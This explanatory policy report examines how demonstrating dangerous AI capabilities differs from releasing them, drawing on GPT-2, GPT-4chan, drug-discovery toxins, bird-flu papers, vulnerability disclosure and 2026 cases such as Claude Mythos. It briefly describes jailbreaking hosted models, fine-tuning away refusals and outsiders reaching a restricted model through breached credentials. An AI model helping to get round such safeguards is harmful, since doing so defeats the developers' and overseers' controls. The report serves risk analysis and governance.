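# Regulating public displays of dangerous AI capabilities before any misuse occurs

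## What is the difference between showing a dangerous capability and releasing it?

A dangerous capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is something the model can do that would materially help a person cause serious harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or assisting weapons work. A developer that discovers such a capability in its own model can demonstrate it, which means giving others evidence that it exists but not the means to use it. The developer can also release the model, which means making it usable by people outside the company. An attacker who has only seen a demonstration still has to obtain the tool, while one with access to a released model already has it, subject to whatever limits the developer has kept in place. This difference matters because governments have begun to intervene before anyone has recorded misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause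 harm.

### Models, weights and safeguards

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules written by hand. During training, the developer's computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program produces useful output. Training is the expensive part. Once it ends, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) identifies the weights as the most important component for governance, because a person who has them can repurpose the model without repeating the training.

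People usually repurpose a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on additional data. Fine-tuning can add a skill or a style, but it can also remove safeguards meant to stop harmful use. Some safeguards are trained into the weights, such as a model's refusal of certain requests. Others, including input and output filters and user monitoring, are separate software that a person running the model on their own machine can leave off.

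Under hosted access, the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send requests through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model. The developer can see the requests and close an account.

### Two earlier schemes

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. A fully open release includes the training data and code along with the weights. Solaiman argues that more openness makes outside auditing and research easier but makes risks harder to control. She also separates the model itself from material that can be released without it. Some of this material, such as evaluation results, helps outsiders analyse risk, and some, such as training code, helps them replicate the model.

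Shevlane (2022) observes in *Structured Access* that a model is both information and a tool. Selective disclosure works well enough for facts, since a government can state how many warheads it has and keep their location secret. It works badly for "how to" information, because users either know too little to operate the technology at all or know enough to do as they like with it. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not run the chatbot unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of it.

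His alternative, structured access, is to let people use the model without giving them its file. This requires controls on use (who may use the model, and for what) and on modification and reproduction, because a user who can alter or rebuild the model can escape the rules on use.

### Seven steps of disclosure

Solaiman's gradient has little detail at the closed end, where a company can publish a great deal about a model that nobody else can access. Dividing that end more finely, and counting both web pages and APIs as hosted access, gives seven steps. Staged release means moving along these steps on a timetable, with pauses to look for harm or prepare defences, as OpenAI tried with GPT-2 in 2019.

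| Step | What the audience gains | Who can use the capability | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | Word that the capability may exist | The developer only | No; a retraction may reduce belief in it |
| Selected outputs | Evidence of some successes | The developer only, unless an output is usable by itself | No |
| Evaluation scores | An estimate of how often the model succeeds | The developer only | No |
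| Published method | Guidance for building a similar model | Anyone with the skill, data and computing power to follow it | No |
| Trusted access | Use of the hosted model, often with fewer safeguards | Vetted users | Yes, for future use |
| Public hosted access | Use of the model behind safeguards and monitoring | Anyone who can open an account | Yes, for future use |
| Downloadable weights | The model itself, to run and alter | Anyone with suitable hardware | No, once others hold copies |

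Suppose a company trains a model called Sieve that finds exploitable flaws in a program's source code. The company first announces that Sieve does this better than most professionals. A criminal who reads the announcement learns that such a tool may be possible, and perhaps that it is worth spending some time and money to pursue. But he cannot tell whether the claim is true, and it does not give him the means to attack anyone.

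The company then posts a video of Sieve breaking into a test machine. The video shows the audience one success but not how many failures the company left out. Solaiman makes the same complaint about closed image generators, whose developers could show only animals or human silhouettes and so reveal little about typical outputs. Unlike those images, the video could also help people carry out attacks. If it includes working attack code for software that people still use, viewers can copy the code and use it against the software's owners without having access to Sieve.

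Evaluation scores come next. If Sieve's published score is 70 out of 100 test tasks, readers can compare it with other tools and judge whether a similar model would be worth building, or whether Sieve would be worth stealing. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. A score of 70 could overstate or understate what Sieve would do for an attacker facing a defended network.

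If the company publishes its method, it explains how it trained Sieve and shares the code and training settings. Nobody outside the company can use Sieve itself, but a rival laboratory or an intelligence service can try to build its own version, without the safeguards and without telling anyone. Solaiman rates replication components as high-risk for this reason. A lone criminal gains less, at least while training remains costly. Shevlane notes that whoever shares this kind of information cannot take it back, and that the first recipients can pass it on.

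Trusted access is the first step at which outsiders operate the model. The company opens accounts for, say, forty security firms and turns off some of the model's refusals so that the firms can produce working attacks and check that their fixes hold. The company reads the logs and can close an account. Solaiman lists shared screens and shared passwords among the ways around access restrictions, and considers the restrictions least reliable when approved users download the model. After an account is closed, its holder also still knows about any flaws they have already found.

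Under public hosted access, anyone can sign up for a version of Sieve that refuses to write attacks. Some users will try to jailbreak it, using prompts designed to get past the safeguards. Others may train an imitation on Sieve's answers, and Shevlane suggests limiting this with quotas on queries. The company can respond to both, and it can also close the service. Solaiman says Meta withdrew the public demo of its Galactica language model within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation.

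Finally, the company puts the weights online. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after launch: monitor use, impose rate limits, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. Whoever has it can fine-tune away Sieve's refusals and share the result. The main practical limit is hardware, since large models do not run on ordinary home computers, although people can rent or borrow bigger ones.

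The steps are ordered by how directly an outsider can use the capability, but danger and permanence don't rise steadily in that order. Publishing a method is irreversible, while access under the two hosted steps after it can be revoked. A well-funded state might gain more from Sieve's training recipe than from a monitored account, while a teenager with a grudge would gain more from the account. A rule that covered only downloads would miss the recipe, and one that treated all outside use alike would regulate access for forty vetted defenders in the same way as access for everyone on the internet.

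A model can also become more widely available than its developer intended. In 2022, Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access and planned to release the weights afterward. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later. An official judging a hosted launch therefore also has to consider the chance that the weights will leak.

### GPT-4chan: a demonstration and a release at once

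In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, showed that the steps can largely overlap. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes the case in detail. Kilcher took GPT-J, an existing open language model, and fine-tuned it on more than 130 million posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan known for far-right hate. He called the result GPT-4chan and let it post on the live board, where users did not know at first that a machine was writing the posts. It wrote over 30,000 posts before he switched it off. The Next Web reported that on one day nine of his bots produced more than a tenth of all posts on /pol/.

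Kilcher described this as a prank, and his video of it demonstrated that a model could pass for a user of the board, at least for a while. But he showed that the model could produce hateful text for a forum by having it post such text on a real one, so the forum's readers were both the audience and, if the posts did harm, the people harmed. The equivalent for Sieve would be a demonstration on a hospital's working network.

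Kilcher also released the model. The online magazine The Gradient (2022) reported that, along with the video, he published a website where anyone could talk to the bot, code to run the model on a server, evaluation scores, and the weights, which he uploaded to Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models. The video outlined the method. So he took every step except trusted access, all at about the same time. Evaluation scores can be weak evidence. For example, Kilcher stressed that GPT-4chan slightly beat other models on a test of truthfulness, but The Gradient replied that on the multiple-choice version all of them, including GPT-4chan, did worse than random guessing.

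Hugging Face had no content policy that fitted the case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the project but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added disclaimers and disabled the features that let non-technical visitors run it with a click. Those changes would have made GPT-4chan harder for the public to use but left the weights available to people with the skills to use them. The company soon limited access and then blocked the model completely. In a discussion thread on the site, *Conditions for availability*, a staff member explained that the team could find no licence or gate that would ensure others used the model only for research. The staff member also conceded that Kilcher had contacted the company weeks before the release, and that it should have asked him to wait.

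By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Hugging Face could end only its own distribution. Other hosts have the same difficulty. *Monet* (2026), a survey of image models tailored for harmful services, found that a public archive still offered 997 of them that the hosting site Civitai no longer carried.

Kilcher defended himself by asking critics for one concrete instance of harm that GPT-4chan had caused, or was likely to cause, that existing models could not. The Gradient compared this to publishing a malware toolkit and declaring it harmless a few days later because nobody had yet demonstrated any damage. The comparison answers part of his challenge, since a few days without demonstrated harm are little evidence of what a downloaded model will do. But Kilcher was also asking, reasonably, what his model added to the tools people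 already had. The magazine replied that GPT-4chan was already tuned for hate speech and so saved a would-be harasser some work. That is plausible, though neither side measured how much work.

### What a regulator has to predict

A government that acts before an attack has to justify its action with a prediction of harm, because it has no attack to cite. What it must predict depends on what the developer has disclosed.

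To justify suppressing the announcement about Sieve, or its test scores, officials would have to expect some readers to believe the news, try to build something similar, and succeed without further help. Any of these steps could fail. A published method makes the last step easier, and the prediction then depends on who has the skill and the computing power. For trusted access, the main question is whether a vetted user will abuse an account or lose control of it. For public hosted access, it is whether attackers can get past the safeguards faster than the company notices them. Once the weights are public, the company can no longer monitor use, so officials have to estimate how many people would want to use Sieve for harm, how many of those could run it, and how much it would add to the flaw-finding tools they already have, which is known as marginal risk.

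Officials who are unsure about a hosted service can also let it open, watch the logs, and have it closed if signs of abuse appear. They can't withdraw a training recipe or a set of weights after release, so the same estimated probability of harm might justify waiting in the hosted case and acting beforehand in the other. Özcan and colleagues warn that the lack of catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could have serious consequences. They are right that the lack of misuse proves little, but it does not prove danger either. A government that wants to act on a prediction still has to say who it expects to do what, which step of disclosure would let them do it, and how sure it is.

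## Does showing a capability help people who would misuse it?

Someone who wants to misuse a dangerous capability may benefit just from learning that it exists, even without a tool. How much they benefit depends on what they already knew, what they can afford, and whether the people they would attack can use the same news to protect themselves. Philosophers and policy researchers have described in some detail how this could happen, but there are few measurements. The best come from software security, where researchers have counted attacks before and after vulnerabilities were disclosed.

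### What an attacker can learn without a tool

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011), a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by the kind of information involved. A data hazard comes from specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the detail. His example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb, an idea that may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already known. There are countless ways to do harm, and pointing out the promising ones saves an adversary the effort of searching for them.

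If the company's video about Sieve, the imaginary flaw-finding model, included working attack code, the code would be a data hazard. The announcement alone would be an idea hazard. If a minister then went on television and called such tools the gravest threat to hospitals, the speech would be an attention hazard, even if newspapers had already printed every fact in it.

Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to try it and succeed. For example, a criminal group might be able to build its own Sieve for $10 million and expect to earn $30 million if it works. If the group thinks the project has a 20% chance of success, the expected return is $6 million and the project isn't worth starting. A convincing demonstration might raise the group's estimate to 60% and the expected return to $18 million. The group would then go ahead, even though nobody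 has told it anything about how to build the model. The same demonstration wouldn't help a group that can't raise the $10 million.

Trying to keep an idea secret can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A regulator who orders a company to take down a video therefore has to consider how many copies exist and who will look for them because of the order.

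Bostrom says he isn't trying to determine how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. His categories describe ways a disclosure could help an attacker, but they don't give an official any reason to think that a particular disclosure did.

### When publication favours the attacker

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined when publishing research with harmful uses would, on balance, increase those harms and when it would reduce them. For attackers, they start with counterfactual possession. Publication adds little if the attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it himself or hearing it from other attackers.

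An attacker can use published research only if he comes across it and understands it. Some publications contain everything he needs, while others leave him with a great deal of expensive work. He may also be able to misuse defensive knowledge, for instance by studying the design of a detection system to evade it.

Together these tests imply that publication most helps people who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this group depends on what is published. A strong scientific insight helps very capable people who had narrowly missed discovering it, code helps less skilled people, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

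Disclosure helps defenders, like attackers, only if they don't already have the knowledge and are able to use it. But defenders also need a remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people will work on one because of the disclosure, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Software is relatively easy to fix, since a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates carry it to users. Locks are harder. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, building by building. Some viruses are harder still, because nobody has managed to make a vaccine against them. The design of a uranium centrifuge is an extreme case, since it helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend against one.

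Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to resemble the locks more than the software. They cite criminals who used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The criminals exploited people's trust in familiar voices, a useful habit that is very hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

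That argument was about the AI of 2020, mainly text and speech generators, and it does not apply neatly to Sieve. Sieve finds software flaws, which owners can patch, so news of a particular flaw may well help defenders. News of Sieve itself is different, because a patch fixes one flaw and an attacker with a similar model can look for the next.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument from their calculation and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This makes sense for a professional norm, because otherwise every researcher could use the same excuse. It makes less sense for a national regulator, which can't set the rules for laboratories abroad and has to ask what its own order would change. The framework also considers only the security benefits of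 publishing, as Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge, so a disclosure could fail their test and still be worth making.

### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019. It published a research paper and the smallest of four versions, but held back the largest because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news stories. It released the other three versions in order of size over the following months, ending with the largest on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

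| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. About 200 people rated each model's output, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment. The score rose 0.19 points from the third version to the fourth, compared with 0.65 from the second to the third. OpenAI cited this small gain in *GPT-2 1.5B release* as a reason for releasing the largest model.

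By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, from August, said that results such as an earlier one from Cornell had made the company more cautious. In that study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had generated the GPT-2 articles and periodically picked some to show, as a propagandist might. This result and the later one measure how convincing the text was, not whether the announcement in February helped anyone who wanted to deceive the public.

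OpenAI's delay in releasing the largest GPT-2 model did test whether outsiders could build one themselves. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it said nobody had yet publicly released a model of the largest size. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then released one while OpenAI was still withholding its own. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington, and collected training text from pages linked on Reddit. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. On most test datasets, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

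OpenAI's paper and code that others had shared were enough for two able students with a generous sponsor to replicate the model. This supports the idea hazard as a mechanism, although we can't separate the effect of the announcement from that of the published method. It is also weak evidence about criminals. A fraudster in 2019 who lacked $50,000 or any interest in machine learning would not have been able or inclined to rebuild the model from the paper, but could have used the weights. The cost barrier has since almost vanished. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who put the original training cost at about $43,000 and could match the model in January 2026 for about $73.

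Withholding the model may also have encouraged the replication. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI's delay of several months was long by the standards of software security, where a month is common. The students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do what they had done, which would make partial publication futile. They also argued that large language models were the best tool for detecting generated text. Bostrom describes a similar reaction, in which an attempt at secrecy gives people a reason to look, though the students' motives were public-spirited.

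OpenAI watched for misuse of GPT-2, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* describes people on public forums discussing how they might abuse the model. The paper attributes this talk to press coverage of the launch. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the talk had died down by the release in May. This is a small, real case of an attention hazard, in which publicity about the danger led some people to consider causing it, though apparently nothing came of it.

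In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. Misuse was clearly possible, because researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Such propaganda might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, a rate the company thought too low to rely on by itself.

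If 1,000 of a million articles came from GPT-2, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would flag 950 of the generated articles and 49,950 of the human ones. Fewer than one flagged article in 50 would have come from GPT-2. OpenAI had estimated in its August update that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

Because generated text was so hard to recognise, the failure to find misuse is weak evidence that there was none. It is better evidence that there was no flood of crude GPT-2 spam, since somebody would probably have traced that. It also can't show whether the delay worked. If misuse was rare, the model may have been too poor to be worth misusing, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. There was no immediate release in 2019 to compare against, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

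### A warning about toxic molecules

The drug-discovery case comes closer to a pure demonstration, because the researchers kept both the tool and the details to themselves. They worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new medicines. According to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), the company had to prepare a conference presentation on how such software could be used for harm. Its researchers adjusted their molecule generator to favour toxic compounds. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that scored within the range they had set, including known nerve agents and new compounds that the software rated as more toxic.

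*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) is a short commentary that reported the finding but left out the specifics that would help someone act on it. This removed most of the data hazard, but the idea was still public, and press coverage drew more attention to it. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to find drugs. Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the paper and works at the college, told Scientific American in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the paper could be a springboard for policy.

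The researchers showed that a company with ordinary drug-discovery software could produce a long list of candidate poisons overnight. The experiment was entirely computational. The toxicity figures were predictions, and nobody made the molecules. A would-be poisoner would still have to produce a substance and deliver it without killing himself, and the researchers tested none of that.

A state with a weapons programme already employs chemists and knows about nerve agents, so it would probably learn little from the paper. A lone attacker without chemical training could not do much with a list of molecules. The people who might gain are those who could run such software and act on its output, but had not thought of using it this way. That group is probably small, though the paper offers no estimate. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the spectre of AI-designed chemical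 weapons unreasonable, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". This argument is strong for states but weaker for people who do not already have such weapons. For them, the difficulty of making the substance is a more important limit on misuse.

The paper's defensive value also depended on who read it. Human nerves can't be patched the way software can, so any protection had to come from the companies that run such models and the governments that oversee them. The paper told them about a risk that, on Lentzos's account, policy had yet to address, which may have justified the publicity. The case shows how little detail a warning needs. But the authors did not compare informed and uninformed chemists, or follow what readers did afterwards, so we don't know whether the paper helped anyone with misuse.

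### The bird flu papers

In late 2011, two teams were waiting to publish papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The virus did not spread between people. The teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

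American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the drafts. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that in December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to remove the details needed to repeat the experiments, because it thought the benefits for vaccines and surveillance did not justify the risk. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority over the journals, so it could only advise them.

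In Bostrom's terms, the board was trying to withhold the data but not the idea. It could hardly have withheld the idea by then, because the world had already learned through the dispute that scientists had made the virus spread between mammals. Redaction could still have slowed people who needed the detailed methods. But public health laboratories needed them too, so somebody had to decide who would receive the full version.

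The board soon changed its mind. In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries, meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva, called for full publication. The American government then asked the board to review revised manuscripts with more information about how the altered viruses spread. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board, meeting on 29 and 30 March, agreed unanimously that Kawaoka's paper should appear in full. The board also voted 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

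The board gave two official reasons, according to dvm360's *Avian flu studies are fit to print, says US biosecurity board*. The revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, and new evidence had shown how knowledge of particular mutations could improve international surveillance. Board member Ken Berns of the University of Florida gave another reason, telling *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to people who needed them and no agency would take on the job. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

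The votes record the opinions of well-informed people who had read the drafts. They do not measure what an attacker would have gained. They also do not show that the December decision was wrong, because by March the manuscripts and the evidence on surveillance had changed, and the board had learned that there was no one to administer its preferred remedy. A third of the board still opposed publishing Fouchier's data. People with the same documents and expertise could disagree about the risk, and no experiment was available to settle the matter.

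Waiting to see whether an attack occurs would not settle the question either. Suppose publication created a 1% chance each year that someone would use the papers to cause an outbreak. The chance of no such outbreak in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026 would be 0.99^14, or about 87%. A record without outbreaks is therefore almost as likely if the papers carry a risk that few governments would accept as it is if they are harmless. For spam or fraud, where attempts are frequent, a few quiet years would be much stronger evidence that publication was harmless, provided someone could detect the attempts.

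The remedy is also harder than in software. A new vaccine takes time to make and distribute, and some people won't take it. Knowing which mutations are dangerous can help laboratories watch for them in birds, which was much of the case for publishing. But that knowledge can't make people immune the way a software update fixes a flaw in a program.

### What happened when people disclosed software flaws

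Unlike the other cases, software security has thousands of dated disclosures and attacks that leave records. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used honeypots, decoy computers that log attempted break-ins, to compare attacks on flaws that were still secret, public but unpatched, or public and patched. On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks. Attacks on a previously secret flaw jumped when the vendor patched it, then declined.

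A patch fixes a flaw, but it also reveals to attackers that the flaw existed, and anyone who compares the old program with the new one can find out where. Users who haven't yet installed the update are then in more danger than before. The paper also found attacks on flaws that nobody had yet made public, so some attackers had evidently found those flaws without help.

Disclosing software flaws also puts pressure on vendors to fix them sooner. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, with those of the website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure multiplied the chance of a vendor releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing the patch on any day, disclosure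 would raise that to about 5%, and the typical wait would fall from about 34 days to about 14.

How much is disclosed, and to whom, also matters. Under full disclosure, a researcher makes the details of a flaw public immediately. Under limited disclosure, the details go first to the vendor or an intermediary, so that the vendor has time to prepare. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws disclosed in each way, using alerts from the intrusion-detection systems of a security company's clients. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the client firms. The effect was larger when researchers were reporting many flaws, perhaps because defenders were busy. The total volume of attacks did not differ between the two.

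So full disclosure brought attacks forward and spread them more widely without adding to their number. This harms a firm that needs a month to install a patch but hardly affects one that needs a day. This finding is the clearest evidence in any of these fields that publishing details helps attackers, but it has limits. Researchers chose which flaws to disclose in full, and those flaws may have differed from the rest in ways that also interested attackers. Alerts and honeypots are also better at detecting mass attacks than a patient spy who breaks into a single network.

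Later work suggests that attackers use only a small share of known flaws, and often do so without published attack code. *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky, Adjerid and colleagues, 2020) examined about 76,000 flaws made public between 2009 and 2018. Attackers had used about 5.5% of them, and only about half of those had working attack code on the public sites that the researchers checked. This does not show that published code makes no difference, because the people who write it tend to choose serious flaws in popular products, as attackers do.

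All of these studies concern specific flaws that a vendor could fix. Like the researchers in these datasets, a developer that publishes a flaw Sieve has found can expect quicker patches and earlier attacks. Publicizing the ferret experiments or a list of toxic molecules can't bring a quicker patch, because there is no vendor to make one.

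## Can developers warn about a capability without giving it away?

Someone who finds a single flaw in a program can tell the vendor privately, wait for a patch and then publish, but a developer whose model finds thousands of flaws has no final patch to wait for. In 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, tried partial disclosure. They told the public that a dangerous capability existed, gave the tool or the details to a few chosen recipients, and withheld the rest. Everyone else had to decide how much to believe, and some people tried to guess what the companies had left out.

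### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it said was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release to the public. Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found them in every major operating system and web browser. The name had leaked the month before, when the company left draft blog posts about the model in a public database.

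Instead of releasing Mythos to the public, Anthropic set up a trusted-access scheme called Project Glasswing. More than forty organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, could use the model to search critical software for flaws and fix them before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic gave the public its claim about the model's capability, some examples and some test scores.

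The scheme did produce repairs. Within two weeks Mozilla said it had used Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and in May Anthropic said its first fifty partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But the security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated that by September people had disclosed only about 10% of the flaws Mythos found, and fixed less than 1%. Mozilla evidently did much better, but elsewhere the work was slow because people still do most of the checking and repairing by hand. Garrity also found that Mythos rated 90% of its bugs as high severity, while the maintainers of the affected projects put the share closer to 60%. Overworked maintainers had to sort through many overrated bugs to find the serious ones.

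Anthropic also had trouble keeping the model within the group. Bloomberg News reported that a few users of a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, partly by using details from a data breach at another company, Mercor. There is no sign that they did any damage, but vetting who gets access offers little protection if outsiders can use the approved accounts.

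### What outsiders could check

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step network attack. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and ranked first among the models AISI compared, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that Anthropic had not made up the capability.

The measurement is rough, though, because with only ten attempts the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 7% and 65%. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of each other, a model that finished the attack 30% of the time would complete each step about 96% of the time. At 90% per step, it would finish only about 3% of the time. Because the attack has so many steps, a company that makes each one slightly harder for an intruder could be much safer than the headline figure suggests.

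Other outsiders had to work from what Anthropic published. One security researcher complained that nobody independent had verified its numbers, and pointed to qualifications in its own technical report. Opus 4.6 had found the Firefox bugs, and Mythos then worked out how to exploit them in an imitation of the browser that lacked some security features. Mythos took full control in 72.4% of cases, but in under 5% without the two most exploitable bugs. Anthropic had openly written that almost every success relied on those two bugs, which Mozilla had already patched, but a reader who saw only the 72.4% figure would have badly overestimated what Mythos could do to an up-to-date browser.

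In another independent test of whether smaller models could do the same work, all eight open models identified one of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had publicised. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

The test shows that cheap models can recognise a flaw once somebody has pointed to it, so Anthropic's silence about unpatched bugs may have protected people more than its refusal to release the model. But the test doesn't show that attackers already had what Anthropic was withholding. The testers knew which flaw they were after, whereas finding it in the first place meant searching programs without knowing whether there was anything to find. Spotting a flaw is also easier than turning it into a working attack.

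Organisations outside Glasswing had no such tool. Anthropic turned down a request for access from a member of a Chinese think tank, though the Chinese embassy denied that its government was involved. Some European banks also lacked access, and the French company Mistral AI began developing its own model in response. Withholding GPT-2 had similarly given students a reason to rebuild it. In June Anthropic extended access to organisations in more than 15 countries, although the White House had earlier refused to let it widen the scheme.

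That month Anthropic also released the next version as two models. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave approved users Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. OpenAI limited the full capability to a small group of testers and plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

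### The lattice papers

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, was a harder test of partial disclosure. Most encryption on the internet depends on problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, though nobody has built one yet. The American standards agency NIST therefore published replacements in 2024, known as post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

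Anthropic had already published attacks on cryptography that its models had found. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes two from July, one against the HAWK signature scheme and one against a deliberately weakened version of the AES cipher. *NSA guidance deepens concern over quantum risk for Bitcoin* (Crypto Valley Journal, 2026) reports that the HAWK attack cut the expected work of breaking the scheme's smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. No working system used HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the method without exposing anyone.

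The November results concerned the lattice standards, which companies had begun to deploy. Anthropic gave the results to outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to Financial Watch's *Bitcoin Unaffected by Anthropic Encryption Finding, Researchers Say* (2026). The 21 cryptographers became known as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Anthropic also shared drafts with the American government.

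The main paper gave a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only for enormous keys. For example, if an old attack on a key of size n takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^500 × n², the new attack is faster only above a size of about 520. If real keys have a size of 200, the old attack takes 2^200 steps and the new one takes more than 2^515, so nobody would use the new one. The actual formulas are more complicated, but Anthropic described the same situation. The cryptocurrency news site The Block reported that Anthropic's method was "dramatically slower" than existing ones at real key sizes.

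CIRG agreed that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards, and called its scale "galactic". It advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum methods and expected others to improve the attack soon. Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that both standards use. The papers therefore had no practical effect on deployed systems, but they were a reason to develop alternatives.

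### The undisclosed weaknesses

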